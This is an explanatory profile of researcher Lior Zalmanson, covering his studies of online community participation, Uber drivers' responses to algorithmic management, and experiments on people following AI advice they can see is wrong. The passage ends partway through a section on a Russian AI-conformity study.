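# Lior Zalmanson: career, research and public views on AI at work

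## Who is Lior Zalmanson, and how did his career develop?

Lior Zalmanson is an Israeli scholar of information systems at Tel Aviv University's Coller School of Management, where he leads the Artificial Intelligence in Management, Labor, and Business Lab (AIMLAB). His best-known studies concern people who work under the direction of software or take its advice. He and his colleagues studied Uber drivers, who get their jobs and ratings through an app. He and his doctoral student Yotam Liel also ran experiments in which people accepted an algorithm's recommendation although they could see it was wrong. Both lines of research test whether workers go on using their own judgment alongside AI, as employers who bring it into ordinary jobs often assume. According to the Israel Young Academy's *Dr. Lior Zalmanson Bio* (2025), his work has informed policy discussions in the Israeli parliament and the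 US Congress.

Lior Zalmanson works in information systems, the business-school field that studies how people and organizations use digital technology. One of his main subjects is algorithmic management, the use of software to do a supervisor's tasks, such as assigning, monitoring and rating work and setting pay. His worry about AI at work is mostly about human agency, a person's capacity to judge, choose and act for themselves. He came to both subjects fairly late, after spending most of his first decade as a researcher studying websites, particularly why people give money, comments or personal details to sites they can use for free.

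### Training and posts

Zalmanson started university at 17. He told the business-school news site Poets and Quants that he had been ordering university catalogs since his first year of high school (Bleizeffer, 2022, *2022 Best 40-Under-40 MBA Professors*). According to The Org's online staff directory (*Lior Zalmanson*), he earned all three of his degrees at Tel Aviv University: a bachelor's in computer science, a master's in technology and information systems management, and a doctorate in information systems.

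Zalmanson first wanted to do research years after he first enrolled, when he took his first graduate course, an elective on knowledge management (how organizations keep and share what their members know). The late Israel Spiegler, who taught it, asked the students to search academic journals for research that would change their view of how people share knowledge. Zalmanson thinks the rest of the class found the lack of structure frustrating, but he loved it. He told Bleizeffer that he only began to imagine himself as a researcher then.

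By 2009 he had a paper at the International Conference on Information Systems, the field's main annual meeting. In *Paying for Content or Paying for Community*, Oestreicher-Singer and Zalmanson (2009) reported that users of a music website who took part socially were more willing to pay for it. Gal Oestreicher-Singer, now a full professor at the Coller School, was his main co-author throughout this period. His doctoral research continued to address the same problem. Zalmanson's project is listed as "The Effect of Social Participation on Monetary Contributions to Content Websites" in the 2015 list of Dan David scholars, reproduced in *DAN DAVID PRIZE AWARD CEREMONY* (Lev-Ari, 2015).

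Zalmanson was a Fulbright fellow at New York University in 2015 and 2016. His host, according to the Fulbright Scholar Program, was Hila Lifshitz-Assaf of the department of Information, Operations and Management Sciences, who later became his co-author. In 2016 he was also a visiting researcher at the Metropolitan Museum of Art's Digital Media Lab, while running a digital culture festival. He then held posts in Israel, including an assistant professorship at the University of Haifa, and joined the Coller School's faculty in 2019.

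Lior Zalmanson is an associate professor at the Coller School of Management, according to the school's faculty list, *Our Scholars*, which is the most recent source for his rank. He was presumably promoted after June 2025, when he was a senior lecturer according to the Israel Young Academy. He is still listed as a senior lecturer in his profile on the school's website, *Dr. Lior Zalmanson*, and as both "Prof." and senior lecturer on the AIMLAB team page.

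The confusion over Zalmanson's title comes partly from translation. The main academic ranks in Israel are lecturer, senior lecturer, associate professor and full professor. A senior lecturer is roughly equivalent to an assistant professor in the United States, which is why several of his biographies add "assistant professor" in brackets after the Israeli title. Americans ordinarily address an assistant professor as "Professor". Israeli universities generally keep "Prof." for the upper two ranks and use "Dr." below them, so a senior lecturer could be "Dr." in Israel and "Prof." abroad at the same time.

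### Why people pay for what they can have for free

The 2009 conference paper grew into Zalmanson's first major publication, *Content or Community* (2013), written with Oestreicher-Singer. It addressed a problem shared by newspapers, music services and video sites, whose customers could find nearly everything free elsewhere. Many sites had adopted the "freemium" model, in which the basic service is free and a minority of users pay for extras. Oestreicher-Singer and Zalmanson suspected that payment had more to do with a person's place in the site's community, whereas the usual assumption was that the heaviest consumers would pay.

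They set out this idea as a "ladder of participation", assembled from earlier writing on online communities. People on the bottom rung only consume content. Those on the next rung organize it, for instance by tagging songs or making playlists. Above them are people who join groups and write posts, and at the top are a few who lead groups of their own. According to the theory of commitment behind the ladder, people who only consume stay while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, participants become attached to the community, and leaders come to feel that they owe it something. The argument is that people who feel attached or obligated will pay more readily than those who are merely getting a good deal.

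Last.fm, an online radio station and social network, was well suited to the study. A $3 monthly subscription removed advertisements, gave priority on the servers and added some playlist features, but it unlocked no additional music, and free users could join and lead groups just as subscribers could. For three months from January 2009, the researchers ran two web crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically. One gathered a random sample of 150,000 users. The other checked the site's list of new subscribers every hour to identify people as soon as they paid, before the benefits of a subscription could change their habits. After removing inactive accounts and some others, the researchers had 39,397 free users and 3,612 new subscribers to compare.

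| Activity on Last.fm | Average, new subscribers | Average, free users | Median, new subscribers | Median, free users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Songs played | 21,688 | 17,616 | 11,039 | 11,265 |
| Tracks marked "loved" | 210 | 66 | 83 | 11 |
| Friends | 21 | 15 | 10 | 9 |
| Groups joined | 9.0 | 5.3 | 3 | 2 |
| Forum posts | 27 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Groups led | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |

On average, subscribers had played 23 percent more songs than free users, but had written about three times as many forum posts and had nearly seven times as many friends who were subscribers. These averages call for some caution, because a minority of very active people accounts for much of the gap in community activity. The median subscriber had listened to no more music than the median free user, as the argument would suggest, but had also never written a forum post, which fits it less well. New subscribers had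 been on the site for an average of 652 days.

Averages like these cannot show that participation leads to payment, since keen users may do more of everything. To address this, Oestreicher-Singer and Zalmanson used propensity score matching, which pairs people who did something with people who looked equally likely to do it but did not, and compares them. They also estimated a hazard model, which relates a user's activity to how soon that user subscribes. Their main result was that willingness to pay rises as people climb the ladder and depends more strongly on community participation than on how much music they consume.

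Matching can only account for what the crawlers recorded, though, and they could not record users' enthusiasm for Last.fm. The paid features may also explain part of the pattern. Subscribers got a radio channel of their "loved" tracks and could see who had visited their page, so people who had marked many tracks or cared about visitors had a practical reason to spend $3, however they felt about the community.

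The pair ran a series of experiments, which can get around the first of these difficulties. For *Your Action Is Needed* (Zalmanson and Oestreicher-Singer, 2015), they built a video website called VideoBook and invited people to browse it for 20 minutes. During the first half of the session, some visitors had to respond to "calls to action", prompts to rate, like, tag or comment on the video, before they could continue. In the second half the prompts stopped, and the researchers recorded what people did voluntarily.

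A single prompt to rate a video made VideoBook visitors significantly more likely to rate others later without being asked. Visitors who saw four prompts donated almost twice as much as those who saw none, and were no less satisfied with the site. There were good reasons to expect the prompts to fail, since most visitors to content sites never contribute, people dislike interruptions, and earlier research suggested that participation grows slowly and is encouraged by other users' reactions, which VideoBook did not offer. In a second study, people who saw the prompts in order from easiest to most demanding donated and participated more than those who saw them in another order. The prompts also had more effect on people who flicked through many videos than on those who watched a few.

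Zalmanson and Oestreicher-Singer connect this to an older finding in psychology that people value things more when they have put effort into them. Their result is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Last.fm data, because the researchers decided who saw the prompts. However, it may not apply as well to subscriptions, because donating at the end of a 20-minute session on an unfamiliar site is different from buying a monthly subscription after almost two years. Paying may also increase participation. The paper cites research by Bapna and Umyarov in which people who had paid for a premium account went on to participate more.

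In 2016 the two researchers published their advice for managers in *MIT Sloan Management Review* as "Turning Content Viewers into Subscribers". According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Lior Zalmanson* page, they extended the idea in a later article with M. Rubin and D. Perez, reporting that a request for feedback can influence what users do even when they ignore the request.

### Trust, and the balance of autonomy and control

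Zalmanson soon turned to the possibility that a technique that gets people to donate might also get them to give away things they would do better to keep. The bibliography dblp lists a 2016 conference paper by Naama Tzur, Zalmanson and Oestreicher-Singer on "the dark side of user participation", about how calls to action affect trust and how much users reveal about themselves. In 2018 a center for cyber law at the University of Haifa gave him a grant to study the same prompts as part of the dark side of the "like". The main publication from this line of work, written with Oestreicher-Singer and Y. Ecker, appeared in *MIS Quarterly* in 2022. It examines the role of trust and social cues (signs of other people on a site, such as likes and comments) when users disclose private information.

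When Zalmanson moved from studying donations to studying disclosure, his research shifted from the website's interests toward the user's. The early papers examine how websites can raise money. The disclosure work treats trust as a possible risk to users as well as an asset to the business, and his later experiments on AI advice also consider trust from the user's side.

With Sarah Lebovitz and Lifshitz-Assaf, his host in New York, Zalmanson also studied hackathons, events at which teams try to build a working product within a few days or less. If nobody coordinates the work, the parts may not fit together, but planning and meetings can use up the little time there is. The three published a short piece for managers, "The Art of Balancing Autonomy and Control", in 2018 and a full study, "Minimal and Adaptive Coordination: How Hackathons' Projects Accelerate Innovation Without Killing It", in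 the *Academy of Management Journal* in 2021. They concluded that teams do best with a light structure that they change as they go.

Zalmanson was writing about Uber drivers by 2017, when he and Mareike Möhlmann presented a conference paper on algorithmic management and drivers' autonomy. Unlike hackathon teams, which mostly direct themselves, Uber drivers have their work assigned and rated by software, although they choose their own hours. The topic is related to his website research, because a site that stops a video until the viewer rates it also uses software to make a person do a task. However, the viewer can close the window without losing anything, while a driver who logs off loses income.

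His work on persuasion developed in a similar way. VideoBook's prompts had changed what people did without giving them an argument. In 2018 Zalmanson, Junius Gunaratne and Oded Nov published a study of the persuasive power of advice from algorithms and from crowds. His experiments with Liel came later. He also did some further work on his first subject. *Challenge Accepted*, by Claussen, Halbinger and Zalmanson, examines how taking part in contests affects people in an online community whose members supply the content.

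### Honors and grants

Zalmanson's early prizes were for his website research. *Content or Community* won the 2014 Social Informatics Best Paper Award. That same year, the Marketing Science Institute, which later issued the VideoBook paper, gave him an award for his proposal on calls to action and donations. In 2015 he received a Dan David scholarship for contributions to research on the "Information Revolution". The Dan David Prize then honored work in three fields each year, one each for the past, the present and the future, and its winners gave a tenth of their prize money to support doctoral and postdoctoral scholars, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Dan David Foundation to award three prizes of $1 million*. The "Information Revolution" was the 2015 field for the present, and the other five scholars in that category all came from computer science departments or schools. According to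 the Coller School of Management, Zalmanson's Fulbright fellowship was the first to go to a business-school PhD.

The Association for Information Systems, the international scholarly society in his field, gave Zalmanson its early career award in 2021 for his research, teaching and service to the community. In 2022 he received the Gordon B. Davis Young Scholar Award from the Information Systems Society of INFORMS, an association for operations research and management science.

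Also in 2022, Poets and Quants named Zalmanson, then 38, one of the 40 best MBA professors under 40, a recognition that had more to do with teaching. He taught courses on user engagement, online communities and information management, and used screenwriting and playwriting exercises in class. He told Bleizeffer that when teaching technology to people who work in high tech, he constantly had to prove that scholarship could add to what they knew from practice. Sharon Toker, a colleague at the Coller School, called him "a poet and quant in the most literal sense" because he had published a book of poems in Hebrew as well as research papers.

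His grants shifted to management by algorithms around 2020. In 2018 he was still funded to study whether Airbnb hosts signal trust and quality through their cancellation policies. The German-Israeli Foundation then gave him a young scientist award for 2020 and 2021 for a project titled "When Algorithms are your Boss", and a 2020 Safra Center grant funded work on the ethics of such management. A short paper on conformity to algorithms won a prize at the 2020 International Conference on Information Systems. In 2022 the Shlomo Shmeltzer Institute for Smart Transportation funded a more practical project on how to train drivers for work under algorithmic management. He later received his largest grant on the subject, a European Research Council Starting Grant to study workplaces where algorithms and human bosses manage side by side.

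## What did he find about workers managed by algorithms?

Zalmanson and his colleagues found that Uber drivers used tricks to win back some control from the app that managed them. He and Möhlmann described these tricks in a 2017 paper, and in 2021 they published a fuller theory of platform work with two co-authors. His current project is about similar questions at ordinary companies, where workers also have a human boss. He has told the press about observations from one company, but most of the project is still planned or in progress.

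### Four ways to get around the app

The term "algorithmic management" is older than their work. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues used it in 2015 in *Working with Machines*, a study of ride-hailing. They interviewed 21 Uber and Lyft drivers and 12 passengers in the United States and read 128 posts from drivers' forums. On both services the app chose a driver for each passenger, and the driver had about 15 seconds to accept. Drivers cooperated more readily when an assignment made sense to them. One had driven as far as 17 miles for a pickup because few other drivers were out. Another refused a distant request after seeing three cars much closer to the passenger, and assumed the system had made a mistake.

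Lee and colleagues had also seen drivers work around the software. Some switched the app off on the way back from a long trip to stay in the area they preferred, and drivers relied on forums to learn how the system worked. Möhlmann, then at Warwick Business School in England, and Zalmanson argue in *Hands on the Wheel* (2017) that Uber's model contains a conflict, because self-employed drivers have a sense of autonomy but the system still has to control them. They interpret the workarounds, which they name guessing, resisting, switching and gaming, as attempts to regain autonomy.

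They drew on interviews with drivers in New York and London and 1,012 posts on the forum UberPeople, according to Warwick Business School's *Uber drivers found to be fighting back against their algorithmic management*. Ola Henfridsson, also at Warwick, worked on the research with them. Uber tracked drivers through their phones and customer reviews, and its system could ban them automatically for low ratings or for disobeying instructions. Commission rates and bonus targets varied, and drivers did not know how Uber calculated them. Drivers who had a problem could only send an email. Zalmanson said drivers felt they were "working for a system rather than a company".

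With so little information, drivers had to guess. Some believed that the app stopped giving them rides when they were close to earning a bonus. Interviews and forum posts cannot show whether they were right, but such beliefs affected what drivers did. Solman (2017) reported in *How Uber drivers game the app and force surge pricing* that the researchers found drivers shared such stories on UberPeople and other drivers echoed them, "creating an urge to act".

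The clearest example of resistance involved UberPOOL, a cheaper service in which passengers heading the same way share a car. Drivers disliked the detours, but they had to agree to take pool rides or face a ban. Some ignored the requests. One wrote on the forum that the requests stopped after two or three days, and joked that Uber probably thought of stopping them as a punishment.

Switching between apps was simpler. Most of the drivers also worked through other ride-hailing apps, such as Lyft, Juno and Gett, and accepted whichever ride offer came first.

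Gaming meant using the software's rules to the driver's advantage. Under surge pricing, Uber raises fares when there are too few drivers to meet demand, so some drivers tried to create a shortage by logging off together. "Guys stay logged off until surge," one wrote on UberPeople, adding that this happened every week. The exchange is good evidence that drivers discussed the tactic, but weaker evidence that enough of them joined in to move prices, which only fare data could show. Drivers also accepted a first UberPOOL passenger and then logged off so that the app could not add a second. Resisting and gaming are hard to tell apart here, and Warwick's announcement describes every way of avoiding UberPOOL as gaming.

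### When matching meets control

The fuller theory appeared in *MIS Quarterly* in 2021 as *Algorithmic management of work on online labor platforms*, which Zalmanson wrote with Möhlmann, Henfridsson and Robert Wayne Gregory. The team again relied mainly on drivers' perceptions, but also interviewed Uber executives and engineers. This was an improvement, since drivers can describe working under the app but have to guess what its designers intended. The result is a "grounded theory", meaning that the team built its explanation from the interviews instead of starting with a hypothesis to test.

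The theory concerns online labor platforms, which use software to match independent workers with customers. Möhlmann and colleagues point out that researchers had paid a lot of attention to how platforms improve matching, but that platforms can also use algorithms to monitor and tightly control the work. *Algorithmic management and gig workers' workplace wellbeing* defines matching to include allocating jobs and adjusting prices to demand, and control to include monitoring and nudging.

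Uber's software matches cars to passengers by offering trips to drivers. When Lee and colleagues did their study, it also used those offers to track how often each driver accepted. Drivers could turn down individual trips, but a low acceptance rate could lead to a review or even removal from the platform.

According to the 2021 paper, matching and control create tensions for drivers over how they carry out the work, what they earn and whether they belong. Möhlmann described similar problems in an article for Warwick Business School about the joint research. Drivers could fit their hours around family or study, but once they logged on they had to follow instructions. They struggled to understand how Uber calculated their earnings, and some suspected manipulation. They were also lonely, with no human manager to contact, and usually didn't know other drivers in their area.

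The paper divides drivers' responses to these tensions into market-like and organization-like behavior. The labels suggest a contrast between a market, where people can take their business to whoever offers the best terms, and an organization, where they have colleagues and superiors. Running Lyft alongside Uber is market-like in this sense. Complaining to the company, or turning to other drivers as one would to colleagues, is closer to how people behave in an organization.

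An imaginary London driver in 2017 can show how the parts fit together:

1. The app matches her with an UberPOOL passenger and gives her a few seconds to answer. She has agreed to take pool rides and could lose her access to Uber if she refuses, so the match comes with control.
2. She is free to go home for the night, but if she stays logged on she is not supposed to pick only ordinary rides. This is a tension over how she does the work.
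3. A second passenger would mean a detour, and she cannot tell from Uber's complicated pay rules whether it would be worth her while. She has no supervisor or colleague to ask, so she looks at the forum, where someone says that the requests stop if you ignore them.
4. She could ignore the request and open Lyft, which would be a market-like response. Or she could email Uber to object and ask other drivers to do the same, much as an employee with a grievance might.

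If she ignores the requests and they stop, she still does not know whether Uber has penalized her in some other way.

Whether drivers are independent traders or part of an organization was also a legal question. The 2017 paper called them self-employed. In 2021, the UK Supreme Court confirmed that they were legally workers, a status that carries some employment rights. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) argues that Uber has nevertheless kept promoting the idea of drivers as entrepreneurs.

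In a 2025 article in Hebrew, Zalmanson, Yotam Liel, Britt Hadar and Gal Oestreicher-Singer examined why people on online work platforms speak up about unfair treatment or keep quiet. According to AIMLAB, the researchers see a risk of exploitation where workers have no proper channel for raising concerns.

### How far do the Uber findings apply?

Interviews at one company cannot show how common each response is. People who post on a drivers' forum probably have more complaints and more interest in tricks than drivers who don't. Most drivers in the study used rival apps, but they worked in two large cities with several apps to choose from, and a driver in a town with only Uber could not do the same.

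Other researchers have seen similar behavior. UNSW BusinessThink's *How Uber drivers revolt against algorithmic management* describes a study by Emma McDaid, Paul Andon and Clinton Free in which drivers turned the app on and off to confuse the algorithm, and phoned customers for information it did not provide. In *Examining the Impact of Algorithmic Control on Uber Drivers' Technostress*, Cram, Wiener and colleagues (2022) studied whether stress from different forms of control leads drivers to use workarounds. Workarounds are probably a recurring part of driving for Uber, but these studies are also about Uber, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of work.

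Some evidence suggests that Uber is unusual even among platforms. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* cites an ethnography, a study based on close observation, in which couriers for the food delivery app Wolt found its management less harsh than Uber's. *Algorithmic management in limbo* compares several platforms and finds that some combine algorithms with hierarchy and control, while others combine them with matching and autonomy. This complicates a theory that Möhlmann and colleagues developed from Uber, where matching comes with tight control.

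*Algorithmic Management*, a critical review of the field, makes a broader version of this objection: researchers have tended to generalize from single cases without connecting them properly to theory, history and geography, and have done little work outside platforms and warehouses. This criticism is aimed at the literature as a whole, but it partly fits the 2021 paper, which bases a theory of online labor platforms on one platform.

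The review also gives reasons to expect different results in other workplaces. Ride-hailing is a rare case in which the system runs without managers needing to step in. Elsewhere the software usually depends on a human manager, who in a warehouse, for example, may discipline a worker after a prompt from the system. A survey in Spain and Germany found that the most common use of algorithmic management was scheduling, which is very different from Uber's automatic bans. Unions and works councils (elected bodies that represent employees) can also influence how a company uses such software, whereas the drivers Möhlmann described mostly dealt with it on their own.

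### Algorithms alongside a human boss

Zalmanson won a European Research Council Starting Grant in the 2023 round for AlgoHumanBoss, a project to study these other workplaces. Such workplaces now exist. *The algorithmic management paradox*, a 2026 review, cites studies of algorithmic management in freight transport, warehouses and remote office work. In his project description on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, Zalmanson asks how supervision changes when algorithms operate alongside a human boss. He planned four subprojects.

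| Subproject | What Zalmanson wants to learn | Planned method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How algorithmic management changes relations between workers and supervisors | Observing both in five organizations from different industries |
| 2 | How managers' roles and practices change | Interviewing a large sample of managers who introduce it |
| 3 | What workers do when a human and an algorithm give conflicting directions | Putting workers through realistic dilemmas in virtual reality |
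| 4 | How to reduce the harm it can do | Ethnographic action research, which combines close observation with efforts to change practice |

Studying five organizations partly answers the complaint about single cases. The virtual reality study could also fill a gap in the Uber work by letting researchers watch what people do in a dilemma instead of relying on what they say they did, although no real jobs are at stake in a simulation. The plan is still entirely qualitative, so it may explain how people respond to two bosses better than it shows how many respond in a given way.

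Zalmanson had tried out part of the idea before the grant. In 2021 he and Yaara Welcman published a study of Facebook Groups, where human administrators and machine learning software both enforce the rules. They adapted the sociologist Georg Simmel's account of relations among three people by replacing one person with an algorithm.

Welcman, who wrote a doctorate on algorithmic trading and traders' work, is now a postdoctoral researcher on the AIMLAB team. Another, the Oxford-trained anthropologist Maayan Cohen, studies an Israeli high-tech company that is automating work at several levels. Jonathan Winter uses experiments and interviews, and one of his projects is on how managers adapt their roles to AI. Omer Hacker, an anthropologist who has since left the team, studied algorithmic management in retail. Tal Stern, a doctoral student who spent about seven years in human resources in the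 tech industry, studies how AI can fit into the relationship between employees and managers.

Most of this research is still under way. AIMLAB's publication list, which runs to 2025, has no paper from the company fieldwork. The lab's recent papers are mostly about other subjects, including politeness toward AI and Liel's experiments on conformity.

### Inside a company adopting AI

Zalmanson gave the most detailed account of the fieldwork so far in a May 2026 interview alongside Lior Schachter, chief technology officer of the Tel Aviv marketing company Natural Intelligence. According to Globes' *How AI can save employees 5-20 hours work per week*, Cohen interviewed dozens of employees, observed executive meetings and mapped how the company worked. AIMLAB says the study followed an organization for two years. By the time of the interview, the company had been adopting AI for more than two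 years, but the researchers had spent almost a year there, so their account of the early period presumably relies on people's memories.

The main observation was that employees treated generative AI as a personal tool. They developed their own ways of writing prompts, believed in them strongly, and were reluctant to share them or copy anyone else's. Zalmanson said the company ended up with "isolated islands" of people working alone. Employees have long held back knowledge because they want credit or fear becoming expendable, but he thinks prompts add another difficulty because people use a chatbot as a private adviser and admit gaps in their knowledge that they would rather not show a colleague or manager.

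Uber drivers, by contrast, swapped theories and tactics with strangers on a forum. This may be because a mass log-off only works if others join in, whereas an employee can benefit from a good prompt on their own. Drivers could also post anonymously, while people at Natural Intelligence would be sharing with colleagues who might judge them.

Schachter also gave some of the company's own figures. He told the board in early 2025 that generative AI had improved productivity by 9 percent, but that number was the share of employees who said they saved five to 20 hours a week. If everyone works 40 hours, those savings would equal about 1 to 4.5 percent of the company's total hours, not counting any smaller savings by other employees. He also said that Google scored advertisements written by AI 25 percent higher than those written by people.

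The study is mainly about people using AI, so it does not yet answer the project's question about algorithms that supervise them. The closest it comes is the company's decision in 2025 to move all its programmers to one AI coding tool, Cursor. Managers could then use a dashboard to track how much of the code AI was writing. The share rose from about 20 percent in August 2025 to 53 percent the following January, and the company later put it at 90 percent. Many veteran employees complained to Schachter that they had been fast and good at a job they loved. He said that even the toughest of them saw the value of the change within two or three months, but the published interview gives only his account.

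## Why do people follow AI advice they can see is wrong?

Liel and Zalmanson argue that some people follow wrong AI advice because disagreeing with it makes them uncomfortable. Their experiments are good evidence that a minority of workers will give an obviously wrong answer when an AI system seems to recommend it. The evidence that discomfort is the reason is weaker, partly because Zalmanson has emphasized different reasons at different times. The workers who gave wrong answers behaved very differently from the Uber drivers who looked for ways around their app.

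### Advice from an algorithm or a crowd

Zalmanson began with a decision that most people find hard, how to save for retirement. In *The Persuasive Power of Algorithmic and Crowdsourced Advice*, Gunaratne, Zalmanson and Nov (2018) compared how users of an online retirement saving system responded to advice from an algorithm and advice based on the average of other users' input. Because the algorithm's advice might simply be better, they varied both the content of the advice and its supposed source. Both kinds of advice improved people's savings, and people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm.

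Gunaratne and Nov (2015) had already run a similar experiment without Zalmanson. In a retirement simulator, 314 people made 34 yearly decisions about how to divide their savings among investments, and their pay depended on their performance. Those who saw an expert's recommendation came closest to their savings goals, ahead of those who saw a comparison with other people. However, a recommendation and a comparison contain different information, so it was hard to tell how much the source mattered, a problem the 2018 design addressed.

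Following an algorithm is reasonable when you are unsure how to invest for retirement. In three online experiments, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021, *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*) found that people relied more on algorithms, relative to social influence, as tasks became more difficult. This suggests that an algorithm should have little advantage over social influence on a task anyone can do, and Liel and Zalmanson chose that kind of task.

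### Asch's experiment with a computer

Liel completed his doctorate in 2025 with Zalmanson and Oestreicher-Singer as advisers, according to his CV. He writes on his Tel Aviv University profile page, *יותם ליאל*, that Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s inspired him. Asch asked students to judge which lines were the same length. Everyone else in the room was an actor posing as a participant, and on some rounds the actors all gave the same wrong answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports that the real participants went along with them in 37 percent of trials on average.

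The result is striking because people conformed even though, as FORRT's *Conformity* explains, there was little uncertainty about the answer. If the lines had been nearly equal, a student could reasonably have concluded that everyone else saw them more accurately.

In *What If an AI Told You That 2 + 2 Is 5?*, Liel and Zalmanson (2020) replaced the actors with AI advice. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay, to do simple perceptual tasks. The workers received misleading advice that they believed an AI system had calculated. Initial results suggested that this advice was highly persuasive, even compared with advice that supposedly came from a crowd.

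The 2025 article is about image classification. In a hypothetical example, a worker has to label a clear photograph of a bicycle as "bicycle" or "motorcycle". An AI system recommends "motorcycle", an error the researchers planted. If she picks "motorcycle", the researchers count it as algorithmic conformity, which means following an algorithm's recommendation against one's own correct judgment.

She might also have misread the picture, so the researchers need to know how well people do without advice. In *Turning Off Your Better Judgment* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2025), participants were able to do the tasks perfectly without support, so honest mistakes should explain very few of the wrong answers. An earlier version, *Turning Off Your Better Judgement* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2023), also compared AI recommendations with identical ones from humans and found that workers were more likely to follow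 the AI.

### How many people conformed?

The 2025 article covers four studies with 1,445 crowd workers. According to AIMLAB, 19 to 26.5 percent of participants conformed to clearly wrong recommendations. The 2023 version covers three studies with 1,085 people. Its range is wider, at 8.8 to 26.5 percent, but Liel and Zalmanson counted tasks there rather than participants.

The share of workers who ever conform can differ widely from the share of tasks on which workers conform. Suppose 100 workers each see ten wrong recommendations, and 20 of them follow five each while the other 80 follow none. Then 20 percent of workers have conformed at least once, but conformity occurred on only 10 percent of tasks. The top figure is 26.5 percent in both cases, which is a little odd. The two could match if each worker saw only one wrong recommendation, or if everyone who conformed did so every time. Otherwise,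 one of the descriptions is probably imprecise.

By either count, most people stuck with the right answer. The share of tasks is the better comparison with Asch's 37 percent of trials, and it is lower in every study. However, Asch's students had to contradict a room full of people in person, while a crowd worker only had to click a different label.

### Four possible reasons

Liel and Zalmanson argue that people follow AI advice they can see is wrong partly because of normative pressure, where disagreeing feels uncomfortable or illegitimate. With informational influence, people agree because they believe the other source knows better. A worker could also follow the advice to save attention or for fear of losing pay. These explanations imply different behavior when a decision has serious consequences for other people.

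| Explanation | What the worker might be thinking | Likely effect of higher stakes for others |
|---|---|---|
| Normative pressure | "That's a bicycle, but I don't feel right overruling the system." | Less conformity, if being right comes to matter more than the discomfort |
| Informational influence | "It looks like a bicycle, but the AI probably knows better." | More conformity, or no change |
| Saving attention | "I'll take the suggested answer and move on." | Less conformity, because she looks more carefully |
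| Fear of losing pay | "That's a bicycle, but I may get marked down for saying so." | Little change, unless she cares more about the consequences than the money |

Liel and Zalmanson found that people conformed less when they thought their decisions had a high real-life impact. This suggests that informational influence is not the whole explanation, since people who believe the AI knows better have even more reason to follow it when a mistake could hurt somebody. The finding does not show whether people conform because of normative pressure or to save attention, because both motives would weaken as people took more care.

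Workers followed AI advice more than human advice, even though copying either takes the same effort. This is some evidence that they weren't only trying to save effort. But a worker in a hurry may prefer to copy the source she trusts more, in which case saving attention and informational influence would both contribute.

The researchers' own account has also changed. In *When Algorithms Lead & Humans Follow*, a talk at Tel Aviv University, Zalmanson (2024) attributed the main result to "authority of competence", workers' belief that algorithms have superior capabilities. This is very close to informational influence. Workers conformed even more if they also thought the algorithm had formal authority, such as control over rewards or penalties. Workers still conformed when the task was to recognize feelings from faces, which people consider less suitable for AI, but in that case they did so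 because of formal authority.

By the 2025 article, Liel and Zalmanson were emphasizing normative pressure, which they trace to the legitimacy of algorithms in social and work settings. The talk covered 1,449 people, only four more than the article, so both are probably based on largely the same experiments. The two explanations overlap, since an algorithm with power over pay may well seem legitimate. But if the same experiments can support one explanation based mainly on competence and another based on discomfort, they probably cannot settle which matters more.

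### What the discomfort measure can show

Liel and Zalmanson measured normative pressure as discomfort at disagreeing with the AI, and they found that it "partially mediated" people's overreliance. A mediator is a step between a cause and its effect. In the usual form of the analysis, researchers estimate how much the cause raises the mediator (*a*), and how much the mediator raises the outcome when the cause is held constant (*b*). They also estimate the effect that remains without the mediator (*c′*). In the simplest case these add up:

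total effect = (*a* × *b*) + *c′*

Liel and Zalmanson found that discomfort only partially mediated the effect on conformity, which leaves room for other explanations. For example, if some feature of the AI advice raised conformity by 10 percentage points and 4 of those points came through discomfort, the other 6 would have to come from something else, such as trust in the AI or a wish to finish quickly.

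The study also does not prove that discomfort makes people conform, because the researchers measured discomfort but did not randomly make some workers more uncomfortable than others. A worker who has already given in may decide afterward that disagreeing would have felt awkward. She may also feel uneasy because she suspects the AI is right, in which case a measure of normative pressure would reflect informational influence.

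A later experiment with 440 people is ambiguous in the same way. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) reports that people were less confident in their own judgments when AI advice contradicted them, and that confidence fell most among those who rejected the advice. This fits the idea that disagreeing with AI is unpleasant, but losing confidence means doubting that one is right, which is closer to informational influence.

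### Could it just be about the money?

Crowd workers have a practical reason to agree with the system. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations* (2026) explains that companies that buy image labels often mix in items with known answers and use them to score workers. A worker who sees the label "motorcycle" next to a picture of a bicycle might suspect that it is the official answer and that contradicting it will lower her score. She could then give the wrong answer without believing it.

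Zalmanson's 2024 results suggest that this is part of the explanation. Workers conformed more when they thought the algorithm might control rewards or penalties, and making its formal authority more explicit increased conformity further. It would be clearer to call this prudence than normative pressure, because the two have different remedies. The term "normative pressure" could still apply, since deferring to whoever controls your pay is a normal part of having a job.

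 An employer could fix it by changing how the company scores its workers, without making anyone more comfortable with disagreement.

Researchers at the University of Bern repeated Asch's experiment with 210 participants, according to PsyPost's *Skeptical scientists revisit Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiments* (2023). Paying participants for correct answers reduced conformity, but some social influence remained, according to Neuroscience News' *conformity* page.

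Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found much the same with AI. In five experiments, 3,132 people faced difficult questions designed so that the AI's advice would be wrong, and they could always decline to answer. When AI was available, "I don't know" responses fell from 44 to 3 percent and accuracy from 27 to 9 percent, while confidence rose from 30 to 76 percent, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. Rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones made people follow the AI less, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without it. The rise in confidence suggests that these people believed the advice, which would be informational influence on hard questions and not a case of giving an answer they could see was wrong.

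### When people conform more to humans

The most direct challenge comes from *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 165 people in Russia considered 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. A control group answered alone. Others joined a video call with six actors, who gave scripted answers aloud before or after the participant. Two more groups heard a robotic voice that they took for an AI system. For one group, the voice gave only its answer, and for the other it added a sentence or two of moral reasoning. On 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answers went against what most people consider right.

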